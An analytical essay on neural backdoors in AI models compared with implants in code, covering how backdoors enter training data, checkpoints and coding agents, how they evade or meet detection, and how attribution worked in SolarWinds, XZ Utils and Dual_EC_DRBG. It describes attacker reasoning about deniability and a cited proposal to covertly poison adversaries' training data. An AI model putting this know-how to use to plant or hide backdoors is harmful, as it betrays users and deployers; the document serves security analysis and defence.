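# Deniability, attribution and detection of neural backdoors, compared with implants in code

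## What a neural backdoor is and why it might be deniable

A neural backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular word, pattern or condition. On every other input the model does what its users expect. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) dates the first published demonstrations to 2017. Implants in code, which are malicious instructions placed in ordinary software, are much older, and defenders have long practice in looking for them. Some writers on security now argue that a backdoor in a model would serve an attacker better because it is harder to find, easier to pass off as a mistake and harder to trace.

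### Weights, training and release

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, into weights and code. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, stored in large tables. The code combines those numbers with the user's input to produce an answer. It is fairly short, and two very different models can share it, so nearly everything that distinguishes one model from another is in the weights.

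Training sets a model's weights; nobody writes them by hand. A program repeatedly gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In symbols, given examples x₁, x₂, … with wanted answers y₁, y₂, …, training adjusts the weights θ to make the sum of L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) as small as possible, where f_θ is the model and L is the measure of error. The formula has no term for where an example came from or why somebody included it, so training fits a planted example in the same way as an honest one.

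Developers usually train a language model first on a huge body of text, much of it from the public internet (pre-training), and then on smaller, chosen datasets that shape how it answers (post-training). Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Some developers keep their checkpoints private and let customers only send inputs and receive outputs. Others publish them, which makes the model open-weight, so anyone can download, run and change it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best private ones, so people do serious work with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is mainly concerned about people who fine-tune open models to remove their safeguards, but people can also add something to a model and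 publish the result.

### A toy example

Guo and his co-authors illustrate the idea with a model that sorts pictures into horses, dogs and cats. It sorts them correctly unless a picture contains a golden star, in which case it always answers "dog". Ordinary testing would miss this, and some made-up figures show why.

Suppose a buyer tests the backdoored model on 10,000 ordinary pictures and it labels 9,800 correctly, an accuracy of 98.0%. A clean model, trained the same way but without the backdoor, labels 9,810 correctly, or 98.1%. The sampling error on a test of that size is about 0.14 percentage points (the square root of 0.98 × 0.02 / 10,000), which is larger than the 0.1-point gap, so the buyer could not tell the two models apart by accuracy. Normally the buyer doesn't even have a clean model for comparison. But when a star is added to each of 1,000 pictures of horses and cats, the backdoored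 model labels 970 of them as dogs. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears, here 97%.

Those two figures correspond to the two goals that Guo and colleagues ascribe to any backdoor attacker, which are to keep performance on clean inputs about the same and to make the trigger work with high probability. Backdoors in real systems can meet both goals. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested backdoors in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by browsing websites or using software tools. The attacks succeeded at high rates, while the agents completed ordinary tasks about as often as cleanly trained ones. The paper concludes that standard performance monitoring does not reliably reveal a compromise.

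### Where a backdoor can enter

The earliest place to insert a backdoor is the training data. An outsider can put material on public websites and hope a developer collects it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this a "spray and pray" operation, since the attacker cannot control whether the material survives filtering, gets into the training run or has the intended effect. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so tampering with it generally takes an insider, who can expect better results.

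The trainer may also be the attacker. A company that lacks the computing power to train a model may hire another firm, which controls every step of the training. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) ranks attackers by how much they control. A supplier of data can alter only the data, and the user can still clean it. A hired training platform can alter the training itself. A supplier of a finished model can alter almost everything, and a user who can reach the model only over the internet cannot inspect or modify it.

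Someone can also tamper with a checkpoint after training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent into a "sleeper" by editing fewer than ten neurons, the network's small computing units. Banerjee and Aarne had ranked direct changes to weights as a lesser threat because they leave clear forensic signs, but their examples were crude, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise. A few targeted edits do not necessarily damage the model as visibly. Microsoft's research nonetheless found that frontier AI agents could identify the anomalous edits, so targeted changes can still leave forensic signs, though less clear ones.

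Last, a backdoor can enter when a third party fine-tunes a published model and offers the new version to others. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as ways to compromise coding agents, which can, for example, let an attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

Users can detect an altered copy by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, with the one the original developer published. In practice, the hash changes whenever anything in the file does. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) observes that not everyone knows to make this comparison or does so habitually. A matching hash proves only that the copy is faithful, so it does not rule out a backdoor that was already in the original.

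### The contrast with an implant in code

A simple implant in code might compare the username with a fixed word and, if they match, skip the password check. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, break every software backdoor into an input source, a trigger, a payload (the steps that follow after the trigger fires) and a privileged state that the attacker reaches. An analyst who finds the username check can point to each of these in the program. A model's weights contain no such line, so the backdoored picture-sorter has no instruction that mentions stars. It has only numbers that differ somewhat from those of a clean model, and training the clean model a second time would also change every number somewhat.

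Model files can carry both neural backdoors and implants in code, and people often confuse the two. Some file formats allow a model file to contain executable code, which runs when the user loads the model. This is an implant in code, even though it is distributed with the weights, and malware scanners are the right tool for it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an incident of this type on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Safer formats block the executable code but, according to the same survey, do nothing about malicious behaviour that the model has learned.

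### Two kinds of deniability

An attacker whose backdoor is discovered can try to deny responsibility in two ways. They have deniability of intent if they can credibly claim that nobody planted the behaviour and that it was an error or a training artefact, meaning an unwanted side effect of training. They have deniability of authorship if they can credibly claim that somebody else planted it.

Someone can easily be able to deny planting a backdoor but not that it was deliberate, or vice versa. A firm that trained a model alone, on its own data, can hardly claim that a stranger planted the backdoor, but it may claim that the behaviour is an accidental artefact of training. Somebody who scattered poisoned text anonymously across the web may remain unknown even if the text, once found, is plainly malicious.

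Thomas and Francillon give the most careful treatment of intent, in work on software backdoors. They call a backdoor intentional when the program contains an explicit path from trigger to payload, as with the username check. They call it deniable when that path runs through what looks like a bug and only non-technical evidence suggests a purpose. If there is no evidence of purpose, they class the flaw as an accidental vulnerability. They argue that a deniable backdoor and an accidental vulnerability are technically indistinguishable. Implants in code can therefore be deniable too, which people arguing that neural backdoors are deniable tend to overlook. All eleven real-world software backdoors in their table had explicit paths, so none was deniable by this test. That is weak evidence that deniable ones are rare, since a successful one would probably be recorded as a bug.

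The test does not work well on weights. A neural network has no such explicit path to find, whether or not anyone intended the behaviour. Microsoft says in its description of its scanner that either "malicious activities or benign failures" in handling a model could produce backdoor-like behaviour.

Thomas and Francillon note that when a software project logs every change, investigators can find the change that introduced a backdoor and its recorded author. That name is only a lead, since an intruder may have used somebody else's account. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025) makes the boldest claim that models are different from code. In it, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, urges the United States to corrupt adversaries' training data in secret. Conti writes that this "preserves deniability" and that one kind of poisoning, in which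 human agents deliver the data from inside a foreign laboratory or supplier, is "nearly impossible to attribute". The article offers no case in support, and the second claim is not obviously about models, because it depends on human agents, whom counter-intelligence officers can catch.

### The argument and the objections to it

Put together, the case for the neural backdoor as the safer weapon runs like this:

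1. When the trigger fires, the misbehaviour looks like the ordinary errors that all models make.
2. Nobody can review weights the way a programmer reviews code.
3. If somebody does find the backdoor, investigators will struggle to tie it to anyone.
4. An attacker therefore risks less by planting a backdoor in weights than by planting an implant in code.

The claim about ordinary errors holds for a single output, because one horse labelled "dog" is unremarkable in a model that gets 2% of pictures wrong. It fails once somebody suspects the star and tests it. A clean model that ignored the star would mislabel about 19 of the 1,000 starred pictures, and not all of them as "dog", while the backdoored model would mislabel 970. The high success rate that the attacker wants also makes the behaviour look unlike an accident.

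Banerjee and Aarne write that poisoned data can bias a model "while leaving no obvious fingerprints in the final system", whereas security tools can flag a code change. This has some theoretical support, as Schneier on Security's *Undetectable Backdoors in Machine-Learning Models* (2022) reproduces a 2022 abstract reporting proofs that no efficient test can detect certain constructed backdoors. INSS, an Israeli security-studies institute, describes forensic attribution for poisoned models as immature and costly.

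If the argument holds, it matters most for governments. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and say the risk of attribution helps restrain them, because exposure damages diplomatic relations and may bring retaliation. An untraceable backdoor would weaken that restraint. But the conclusion compares neural backdoors with implants in code, and the three claims that lead to it are mostly about weights. The conclusion also requires implants in code to do worse on the same points, and it is far from certain that they do worse on deniability of intent.

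The first of three objections to this argument is that triggers are unreliable. A software check responds to an exact string, but Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate a language model's backdoor too, and in some models a single fragment was enough. The backdoor may therefore activate in front of the wrong person. It may also fail to activate when the trigger is present.

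Retraining can weaken backdoors. Li and colleagues list fine-tuning on a small clean dataset as a defence available to users, and many users fine-tune the models they download for reasons unrelated to security. How much this helps is disputed. Microsoft cites work by the AI developer Anthropic in which several safety training methods failed to remove backdoors the researchers had planted.

Audits, which search a model's weights or behaviour for something hidden, are also improving. Microsoft's scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger, and in tests on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights it found planted backdoors with few false alarms. But it needs access to the model's files, and it works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. *Can Open Be Too Open?* likewise describes existing detectors as generally effective but often unable to recognise poisoning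 that uses no trigger.

### What the attacker stands to lose and gain

These claims bear on different quantities, and it helps to write the quantities down. With P(…) for the probability of an event, the attacker's expected loss is:

**Expected penalty = P(noticed) × P(judged deliberate, if noticed) × P(traced, if judged deliberate) × penalty**

P(noticed) is the chance that anyone becomes aware of the hidden behaviour, through an audit, an accidental encounter with the trigger or an inquiry into damage. P(judged deliberate, if noticed) is the chance that those who noticed it conclude that somebody planted it. Deniability of intent means keeping this chance low. P(traced, if judged deliberate) is the chance of attribution, which means establishing, to a stated standard of proof, who planted it. Deniability of authorship means keeping that chance low. The standard matters because a government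 may retaliate on evidence that would not secure a conviction in court. The penalty might be prison for an insider or sanctions for a state.

Because the factors multiply, an attacker needs only one of them to be close to zero. A backdoor that auditors find easily still carries little risk for the attacker if nobody can ever tell who planted it. The detection asymmetry, the claimed difference between weights and code in the chance of being caught, is therefore not enough to compare the two. The comparison also requires working out the same product for an implant in code.

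On the other side of the ledger:

**Expected gain = P(backdoor still present) × P(trigger works when wanted) × value**

P(backdoor still present) is the probability that the model the victim is running contains the backdoor when the attacker wants to use it. Filtering may have kept the poisoned data out of training, later fine-tuning may have erased its effect, or the victim may have moved to a newer model. P(trigger works when wanted) is the probability that the trigger works when the attacker wants it to, given that the backdoor is present. It resembles the attack success rate but is usually lower, because a researcher measuring that rate puts the trigger directly into the input, while an attacker has to get it into the input of someone else's model, where it may arrive altered. Value is what a success is worth to the attacker.

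The deniability argument is only about the penalty. An attacker choosing between weights and code would care about the gain minus the penalty, so a backdoor that carries almost no risk is still a poor choice if it will probably be gone, or probably won't fire, when it is needed. The two formulas also can't be filled in separately, because each use of the trigger gives the attacker a chance to collect the value and gives the victim another example of the behaviour to examine.

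## How implants in code are found and traced

A backdoor in a model's weights is safer for an attacker than an implant in code only if people are more likely to notice the implant, judge it deliberate and trace it. For code, at least, a public record exists to check. In SolarWinds and XZ Utils, two of the best-documented cases, the investigators who found the implant had little doubt that it was deliberate, but finding it took a good deal of luck. The US government traced the SolarWinds implant to a foreign intelligence service, but nobody has traced the XZ Utils implant to a person.

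### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, software that monitors computer networks, including many in the US government. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), by Congress's auditors at GAO, dates the break-in to as early as January 2019. According to SolarWinds, the intruders did a test run in October 2019 and then put a backdoor, which investigators call SUNBURST, into Orion updates released between March and June 2020. Their tool inserted the backdoor while the company's servers were turning source code into the finished program. The stored source code was unchanged, so a programmer who read all of it would not have found the backdoor. SolarWinds then signed the updates with its own digital certificate, as it did with any release.

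One of the victims discovered the implant. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that his security firm received an alert in late November 2020 because an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. Staff found that the employee had not registered it. More than 100 people worked on the investigation. After running out of other leads on how the intruders got in, they decompiled the firm's whole SolarWinds installation, turning the finished program back into readable code, and found the implant. FireEye informed SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

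FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates the signature on one tainted file to 24 March 2020, so the implant had gone unrecognised for about eight and a half months. It could have been found sooner. Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* cites a Wired report that in late May 2020 the US Justice Department noticed odd traffic from a server running a trial copy of Orion, but did not understand what it meant.

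Nobody seriously proposed that SUNBURST was a bug. It lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation, looked for security tools before it did anything, and disguised its messages as Orion's own traffic. Establishing who wrote it was harder. The evidence Mandia described mostly concerned the intruders' conduct. They went after specific people and information, as if working from a list of requirements, and they left traces that FireEye could compare with 17 years of records from earlier investigations. CyberScoop likewise lists the type of breach and the attackers' keyword searches among the factors that led FireEye to suspect Russia. The malware itself helped less. FireEye reported that one follow-up tool shared no code with any known malware, and at first gave the group only a placeholder name, UNC2452.

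According to DomainTools, a security company, leaks to the press first publicly linked SUNBURST to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, when official statements went no further than "likely Russian in origin". In January 2021 the security firm Kaspersky published the first technical link between SUNBURST and known malware, an older backdoor called Kazuar. The two resembled each other in the formula for how long they waited between contacts with their operators, an unusual modification of a standard hashing method, and the way they generated an identifier for each victim. Kaspersky listed five possible explanations without choosing between them: the same group wrote both, one group borrowed ideas from the other, both bought from one supplier, a developer changed teams, or somebody planted the resemblance to shift the blame. Other researchers had tentatively tied Kazuar to a group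 called Turla, which the US Justice Department has since said is part of a different Russian service, the FSB. The resemblance, if it was evidence of who was behind SUNBURST, therefore suggested the FSB rather than the SVR, which the US government later named.

On 15 April 2021 the White House (2021) named the SVR as the attacker and said that US intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in the attribution. As part of a wider response to Russian conduct, it announced sanctions on six Russian technology companies that support the Russian services' cyber programme and expelled ten diplomatic personnel. These penalties came four months after the attack was discovered. The White House did not publish the intelligence behind the attribution, so outsiders cannot check the evidence, and no court had to accept it.

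### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a small data-compression tool that almost every Linux system includes. A user called Jia Tan had contributed to it since at least late 2021, according to The Intercept (2024), and earned enough trust to help run the project. Two releases in early 2024 contained a backdoor that could let an attacker bypass the login on a remote server. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the releases to late February and 9 March.

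Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who described himself as "not a security researcher", found the xz backdoor because logins on a test machine had become slow. Freund (2024) reported on 29 March, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, that a failed login took 0.807 seconds, up from 0.299. He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. The implant had been publicly available for about five weeks and had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux.

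As with SolarWinds, reading the public source code would not have been enough to find the backdoor. One part of it was only in the packaged release files, and most of the rest was in the project's repository, disguised as compressed test data. Freund found it by measuring where the program's execution diverged when the backdoor was active.

Freund also explained why he suspected the person who had committed the code. The first tainted release caused crashes and memory errors on some systems, and over several weeks the same account changed the code to fix them and discussed the changes on mailing lists. Freund reasoned that either the account's owner was involved or somebody had thoroughly taken over the owner's machine, and that the public discussion made the second less likely. The attacker needed the repairs to make the implant work reliably, but they also became evidence of intent. LWN's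 *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* adds that Tan rewrote the project's security policy to contain the disclosure of flaws, redirected reports from an automated testing service, and pressed Linux distributors to ship the tainted versions quickly. Together, these actions are very hard to explain as an honest mistake.

Investigators have traced the implant only as far as the account. The account's recorded working hours and time zone offered clues, but a participant on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024) objected that anyone can fake a time zone, and that the pattern of hours suggested somebody did most of the routine work in another country. Researchers at Kaspersky noticed that the malicious changes, on 23–26 February and 8–9 March, fell well outside the account's usual hours. They suggested that a second person might have used the account, its owner might have been in a hurry,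 or a team might have been behind it all along.

None of this has revealed who was responsible. The Nightly, an Australian outlet, quoted a man who boasted that he had put in the backdoor, but his claim remains uncorroborated. In July 2026, both FOSS Force (2026) and Mastronardi (2026), in *Half a Second*, a book about the affair, still described the person responsible as unidentified. Thomas and Francillon warned that the author recorded in a change log is only a lead. In this case the log was complete and public, but the author recorded in it was an invented person.

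The outcomes probably differed partly because one attacker had used the implant more than the other. The SolarWinds intruders spent months inside their victims' networks, where they left traces that experienced investigators could compare with older ones. FOSS Force reports no confirmed widespread exploitation of the XZ backdoor, so investigators had few or no break-ins to study.

### Thompson's argument about source code

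Both attackers relied on differences between the source code that people read and the program that computers run. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, had described the most extreme form of this problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example used a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute.

Thompson imagined a compiler with two hidden additions. The first recognises the system's login program and inserts a backdoor while compiling it. The second recognises the compiler's own source code and inserts both additions into the new compiler. Once somebody has built such a compiler, they can delete the additions from its source. Anyone who recompiles the clean source with the tainted compiler gets another tainted compiler, so the backdoor survives every rebuild even though it appears in neither program's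 source. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself, and that no amount of checking source code protects you.

This weakens the claim that code is safer for defenders because people can review it, but there are partial remedies. David A. Wheeler showed in the 2000s that a defender can check a suspect compiler by compiling its source with a second, independent compiler, using the result to compile the same source again, and comparing the output with the suspect compiler. In suitable conditions the two should match exactly, so a difference needs explaining. Many open-source projects now aim for reproducible builds, which let anyone build a program from source and get an identical file. SolarWinds adopted a version of this after the attack, building its software in three separate environments and comparing the results, which would catch code inserted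 in only one of them.

Defenders could have found a discrepancy in XZ just by comparing the release files with the repository, though they might not have understood it. Defenders of code therefore have a reference to compare against, even when they can't trust their own reading of the code. The section on inspecting weights covers whether anything similar exists for them.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

A third case was very different because the possible backdoor was public. Dual_EC_DRBG is a method for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. NIST, the US standards agency, included it in a standard published in 2006, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted it. The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. The standard printed both points but did not show how they were chosen.

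In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that the generator's points P and Q are related by a number d such that P = dQ. Computing d from P and Q is infeasible, but a person who chose the points could have picked d first. Anyone who knows d can work out the generator's internal state from a short stretch of its output, predict everything it produces next, and so perhaps decrypt messages that rely on it. Shumow and Ferguson said that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor, and that they did not know whether the designers had been aware of the relationship.

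The two points look the same whether somebody kept d, threw it away or never had it, so examining them could not settle the matter. The generator was slow and its output slightly biased, which was consistent with either a deliberate backdoor or a mediocre design. For six years, defenders of the standard could say that the points were an ordinary technical choice.

Leaked documents, rather than mathematics, changed most people's minds about Dual_EC_DRBG. In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards, and The New York Times identified Dual_EC_DRBG as one of them. NIST advised against using it that month and removed it from its recommendations the following year. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA director of research, called the agency's failure to drop its support "regrettable".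 He did not admit that anybody had planted a backdoor, and nobody has published d, the secret number that would let its holder predict the generator's output.

Of the three cases, Dual_EC_DRBG is closest to a neural backdoor. Its suspicious part is a pair of numbers, whereas SUNBURST contained malicious instructions that an analyst could point to. This made intent deniable, but only if the numbers had been in the design from the beginning. Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own Q. In December 2015 it disclosed that it had found unauthorised code in the firewalls' operating system, and outside researchers worked out that somebody had replaced Q in 2012. The new number itself looked no more suspicious than the old one, but because Juniper had not authorised the change, it was hard to pass off as a design choice.

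### Harmful code inside model files

The malware in some model files on Hugging Face is also an implant in code. Python's widely used pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding saved data, and those instructions can call other functions on the user's computer. Malicious instructions run before the model receives any input, and removing them doesn't change the model's answers.

A typical scanner reads the file's instructions without running them and flags calls that a model file shouldn't need, such as starting a command shell or opening a network connection. It doesn't examine how the weights affect the model's behavior, and it can also miss malicious code. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged.

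In 2024 another firm, JFrog, reported about a hundred models on the hub that contained harmful code. One had code meant to give an outsider control of the user's machine by connecting to an address on a South Korean research network. JFrog thought the uploader might have been a researcher running an experiment. The uploader's identity and motive stayed uncertain even though JFrog had found an explicit malicious instruction and a network address.

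Attackers can also reach users of AI systems through ordinary software packages. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) describes a tainted version of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call many different AI models. It stole passwords and keys as soon as Python started, and could download further code. Such attackers are sometimes traced. Flare's *Unmasking TeamPCP* (2026) describes how a group used one stolen access token to compromise five software ecosystems in five days in March 2026, and how Flare identified those responsible by August, five months later. This is a security vendor's account of its own success, and identifying attackers is not the same as convicting them. The operator of the XZ account, who was far more patient, has stayed hidden for more than two years.

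### The public record for weights

By December 2026 no malicious backdoor had been publicly confirmed in the weights of a deployed model. The Qwen upload attempt of October 2026 needs separate treatment. The record does contain demonstrations. In 2023 the company Mithril Security altered an open-weight model so that it gave a false answer about the first moon landing, and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that resembled the original developer's. The company announced this itself, to make a point about provenance. The backdoors that Anthropic's researchers planted, and those on which Microsoft tested its scanner, were never used in attacks outside the laboratory.

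An incident at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was closer in motive. In October 2024 the company said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a model. This confirms that insiders sometimes sabotage training, but ByteDance said the interference disrupted a research project and did not report any hidden behaviour activated by a trigger.

It is tempting to conclude that neural backdoors are rare. They may be, but an empty record would also result if they were common and people seldom found them. Suppose attackers have planted N backdoors, and that each independently has a probability q of being found, confirmed and made public. Then:

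**P(empty record) = (1 − q)^N**

In an invented example, it seems equally likely at the outset that attackers have planted no backdoors or 20. If q, the chance that any one backdoor enters the record, is 2%, the record would still be empty with 20 backdoors in circulation 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of the time. With no backdoors it would always be empty. An empty record should therefore raise the probability that there are none from 50% to only 60%. If q were 30%, the chance of an empty record with 20 backdoors would be 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%, and an empty record would be close to proof that there are none. Until somebody has an independent estimate of q, the record can't be used to tell much about how common these backdoors are.

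There are reasons to think q has been low. Freund noticed the XZ backdoor because its extra work slowed every login. A backdoor in weights normally adds no such delay, since the model performs much the same arithmetic with or without the hidden behaviour. A developer who finds one may take it for a training artefact, retrain the model and publish nothing. On the other hand, attackers may have had little reason to plant backdoors in weights, since stealing passwords through a poisoned package evidently still works and brings immediate results.

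The same selection effect distorts the record for code. The times to discovery, five weeks for XZ and eight and a half months for SolarWinds, exclude any implants that are still in place. The XZ backdoor might well be one of those if it had run half a second faster. The cases in the table therefore give a fair idea of what happens after discovery, but they make discovery look more likely than it is.

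| Case | How it came to light | Time unnoticed | Evidence about the author | Anyone named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | FireEye investigated a break-in at its own offices | About 8½ months | Intruders' methods and targets; unpublished US intelligence | Russia's SVR, in April 2021 |
| XZ Utils | Freund looked into slow logins | About 5 weeks | The account's changes, messages and working hours | Only the "Jia Tan" account |
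| Dual_EC_DRBG | Two researchers analysed the published standard | About 1 year to suspicion, 7 to the leak | Leaked documents | The NSA, by the press; it has not admitted a backdoor |
| Model file reported by JFrog, 2024 | JFrog scanned models on Hugging Face | Unknown | An address on a South Korean research network | No |
| Weights of a deployed model | No confirmed malicious case | – | – | – |

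## Telling a planted behaviour from an accident or an error

A model's weights alone cannot prove that a behaviour was planted intentionally. Suppose that two developers separately release models with identical weights. Both models write sound code until a request mentions a certain town, and then they write code that an intruder could easily break into. One developer planted this behaviour, while the other unknowingly got it from carelessly collected training data. Any test would give the same result on both models, so nobody could work out from the models which developer was the attacker.

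Two real training runs would never match like this, but the argument only requires that a match be possible. It is possible because training fits examples in the same way whether or not someone planted them.

It would be a mistake to conclude that weights are no evidence of intent at all. They can still make planting more or less likely, depending on how often such a behaviour turns up without an attacker:

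**Odds of tampering afterwards = odds beforehand × P(behaviour | tampering) / P(behaviour | no tampering)**

As an invented example, suppose investigators think somebody has tampered with 1% of models of this kind, which is odds of 1 to 99. If the behaviour is 50 times as common in tampered models as in others, finding it raises the odds to about 1 to 2, or a probability of one in three. If it is nearly as common in the others, finding it barely changes the odds. Whether triggered misbehaviour can pass as ordinary error therefore depends partly on how often the same behaviour arises by accident.

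Evidence from outside the weights can better distinguish a planted behaviour from an accident. The developer who planted the behaviour may have kept the training examples that taught it, a test of how often the town's name triggered it, or messages about the plan. The careless developer would have none of these, and might be able to point to the ordinary web pages that the behaviour came from.

### Four explanations

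When a model misbehaves, the cause may be a random error, a training artefact, an unintended link between input and behaviour, or a planted backdoor.

Random errors vary from run to run. Language models usually choose each word partly by chance, so the same request can get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Researchers at Anthropic found that combining several answers reduces this inconsistency. A training artefact comes from a gap or fault in training, such as a word the model should have learned but hardly ever saw, and it recurs whenever an input exposes the fault. An unintended link is a real pattern in the training data that the model has learned and applies where nobody wanted it. For example, a picture-sorter trained on photographs that showed dogs mostly in sunshine might treat sunshine as a sign of a dog. This is also a training artefact, but an investigator would look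 for something present in the data rather than something missing.

Subtler behaviours can also arise either by accident or by design. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) note in *Unknown Unknowns* that covert ways of steering users, such as flattery and slanted advice, can emerge unintentionally when developers train a model on human ratings, and that an attacker can also introduce them through poisoned data or covert fine-tuning.

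### What repetition can settle

Random error is the easiest explanation to rule out. Suppose a model misbehaves in 19 of 20 runs when the request contains a certain phrase, and in none of 20 runs without it. If errors struck at random in 1% of runs, the probability of 19 in 20 would be:

**20 × 0.01¹⁹ × 0.99 ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁷**

If the model's normal error rate is 1%, the probability of 19 errors in 20 runs is about 2 in 10³⁷. The 1% is an assumption that 20 clean runs can't establish, because a model with an error rate of 14% would still complete 20 runs without a mistake about one time in twenty. But even at 14%, the probability of 19 errors in 20 runs is only about 1 in 10¹⁵. The defence also gains little by arguing that the investigator tried many phrases and reported the one that worked. With a million phrases and a 1% error rate, the chance that any of them would give this result is about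 2 in 10³¹.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Some systems always give the same answer to the same request, so repeating it 20 times provides only one observation. An investigator can avoid this by putting the phrase into 20 different requests.

This rules out chance, but it does not yet show that the behaviour was planted, because a model can repeat a link it learned by accident as reliably as one an attacker trained into it.

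Rare behaviour is harder to detect because someone has to both encounter it and recognise it. If a model misbehaves in 1 run in 100,000, the probability of seeing this at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which reaches 95% after about 300,000 runs. Srivastav and colleagues showed that false alarms far outnumber real cases in an audit for rare behaviours unless the detector almost never raises a false alarm. In those 300,000 runs, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers would produce about 3,000 false alarms, alongside about three real cases.

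An attacker can most plausibly deny planting a behaviour that has been seen only once in 300,000 runs, because it looks just like a random error. That excuse may fail if somebody saved the input. If the behaviour is rare only because its trigger is rare, and the trigger is reliable, running the saved input another 20 times should reproduce the behaviour repeatedly. A random error with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of recurring in those 20 runs.

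### Glitch tokens

Some triggers arise without an attacker. A language model reads text as tokens, short chunks from a fixed vocabulary. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) reported that certain tokens made OpenAI's models behave very strangely. ChatGPT reliably answered "distribute" when asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", and an older model replied "You're a jerk." when asked to repeat "StreamerBot". Rumbelow and Watkins tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary and found 374 that caused trouble, about 133 of which they called "truly weird".

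Rumbelow and Watkins proposed an accidental cause for the effect of SolidGoldMagikarp. They suggested that OpenAI had built the vocabulary from text scraped from the web but trained the models on a more carefully chosen collection, so the models had hardly seen some of the tokens and had not learned what to do with them. Somebody who saw only the behaviour might well suspect a planted trigger, because hardly anyone would type such an odd string by chance, its effect was specific and repeatable, and the model was otherwise normal.

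Most of the strings have innocent origins. *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* traces several of them, including SolidGoldMagikarp, to users of a Reddit forum where people take turns counting upward. Others came from computer game logs and the back ends of online shops. The source of one string, made of question marks and hyphens, remained unknown, and that string had prompted the crudest insult. An investigator who had only that string would have found it harder to show that nobody planted it.

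Training records can show whether a behaviour was planted, an accident or an error. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed measures for spotting under-trained tokens from a model's weights, and checked them on OLMo, a model whose training data is public. They counted how often each token appeared in the data and found that their measures closely tracked the counts. Across the models they tested, under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary.

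Developers have not got rid of glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. It also reports that 11.86% of the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight Chinese model, failed at least one of three tests: repeating the token, spelling it and counting its letters. This definition is broader than Land and Bartolo's, so the percentages are not comparable. In one *GlitchPatch* example, a model asked about "fortawesome" described a game about building forts. When a space was added after "fort", it correctly described a library of icons.

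Anyone accused of planting a trigger can point to glitch tokens, which are strings that make models behave strangely by accident. This defence is weaker if the trigger's effect is useful to an attacker, because glitch tokens tend to make models evasive, confused or rude, and their effects can change over time. ChatGPT at first repeated "Smartstocks" as "Followers", and a couple of weeks later as "406". A string that reliably made a model leave a password check out of its code would not look much like a glitch token.

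### Weaknesses in normally trained models

Ordinary training can also accidentally produce triggers that an attacker could use. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 models downloaded from public sources and found 315 "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model. In an image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong label for 93.82% of 50,000 photographs. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews reversed a language model's classification of 90% of them.

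Tao and colleagues define a backdoor vulnerability without reference to intent, so both planted and natural backdoors qualify. The definition requires that the model have normal accuracy, that the trigger work on most inputs, and that a person looking at the changed input would still classify it correctly. Tao and colleagues traced the natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. They assumed that nobody had tampered with the 56 models, which is fair when every model has the weakness.

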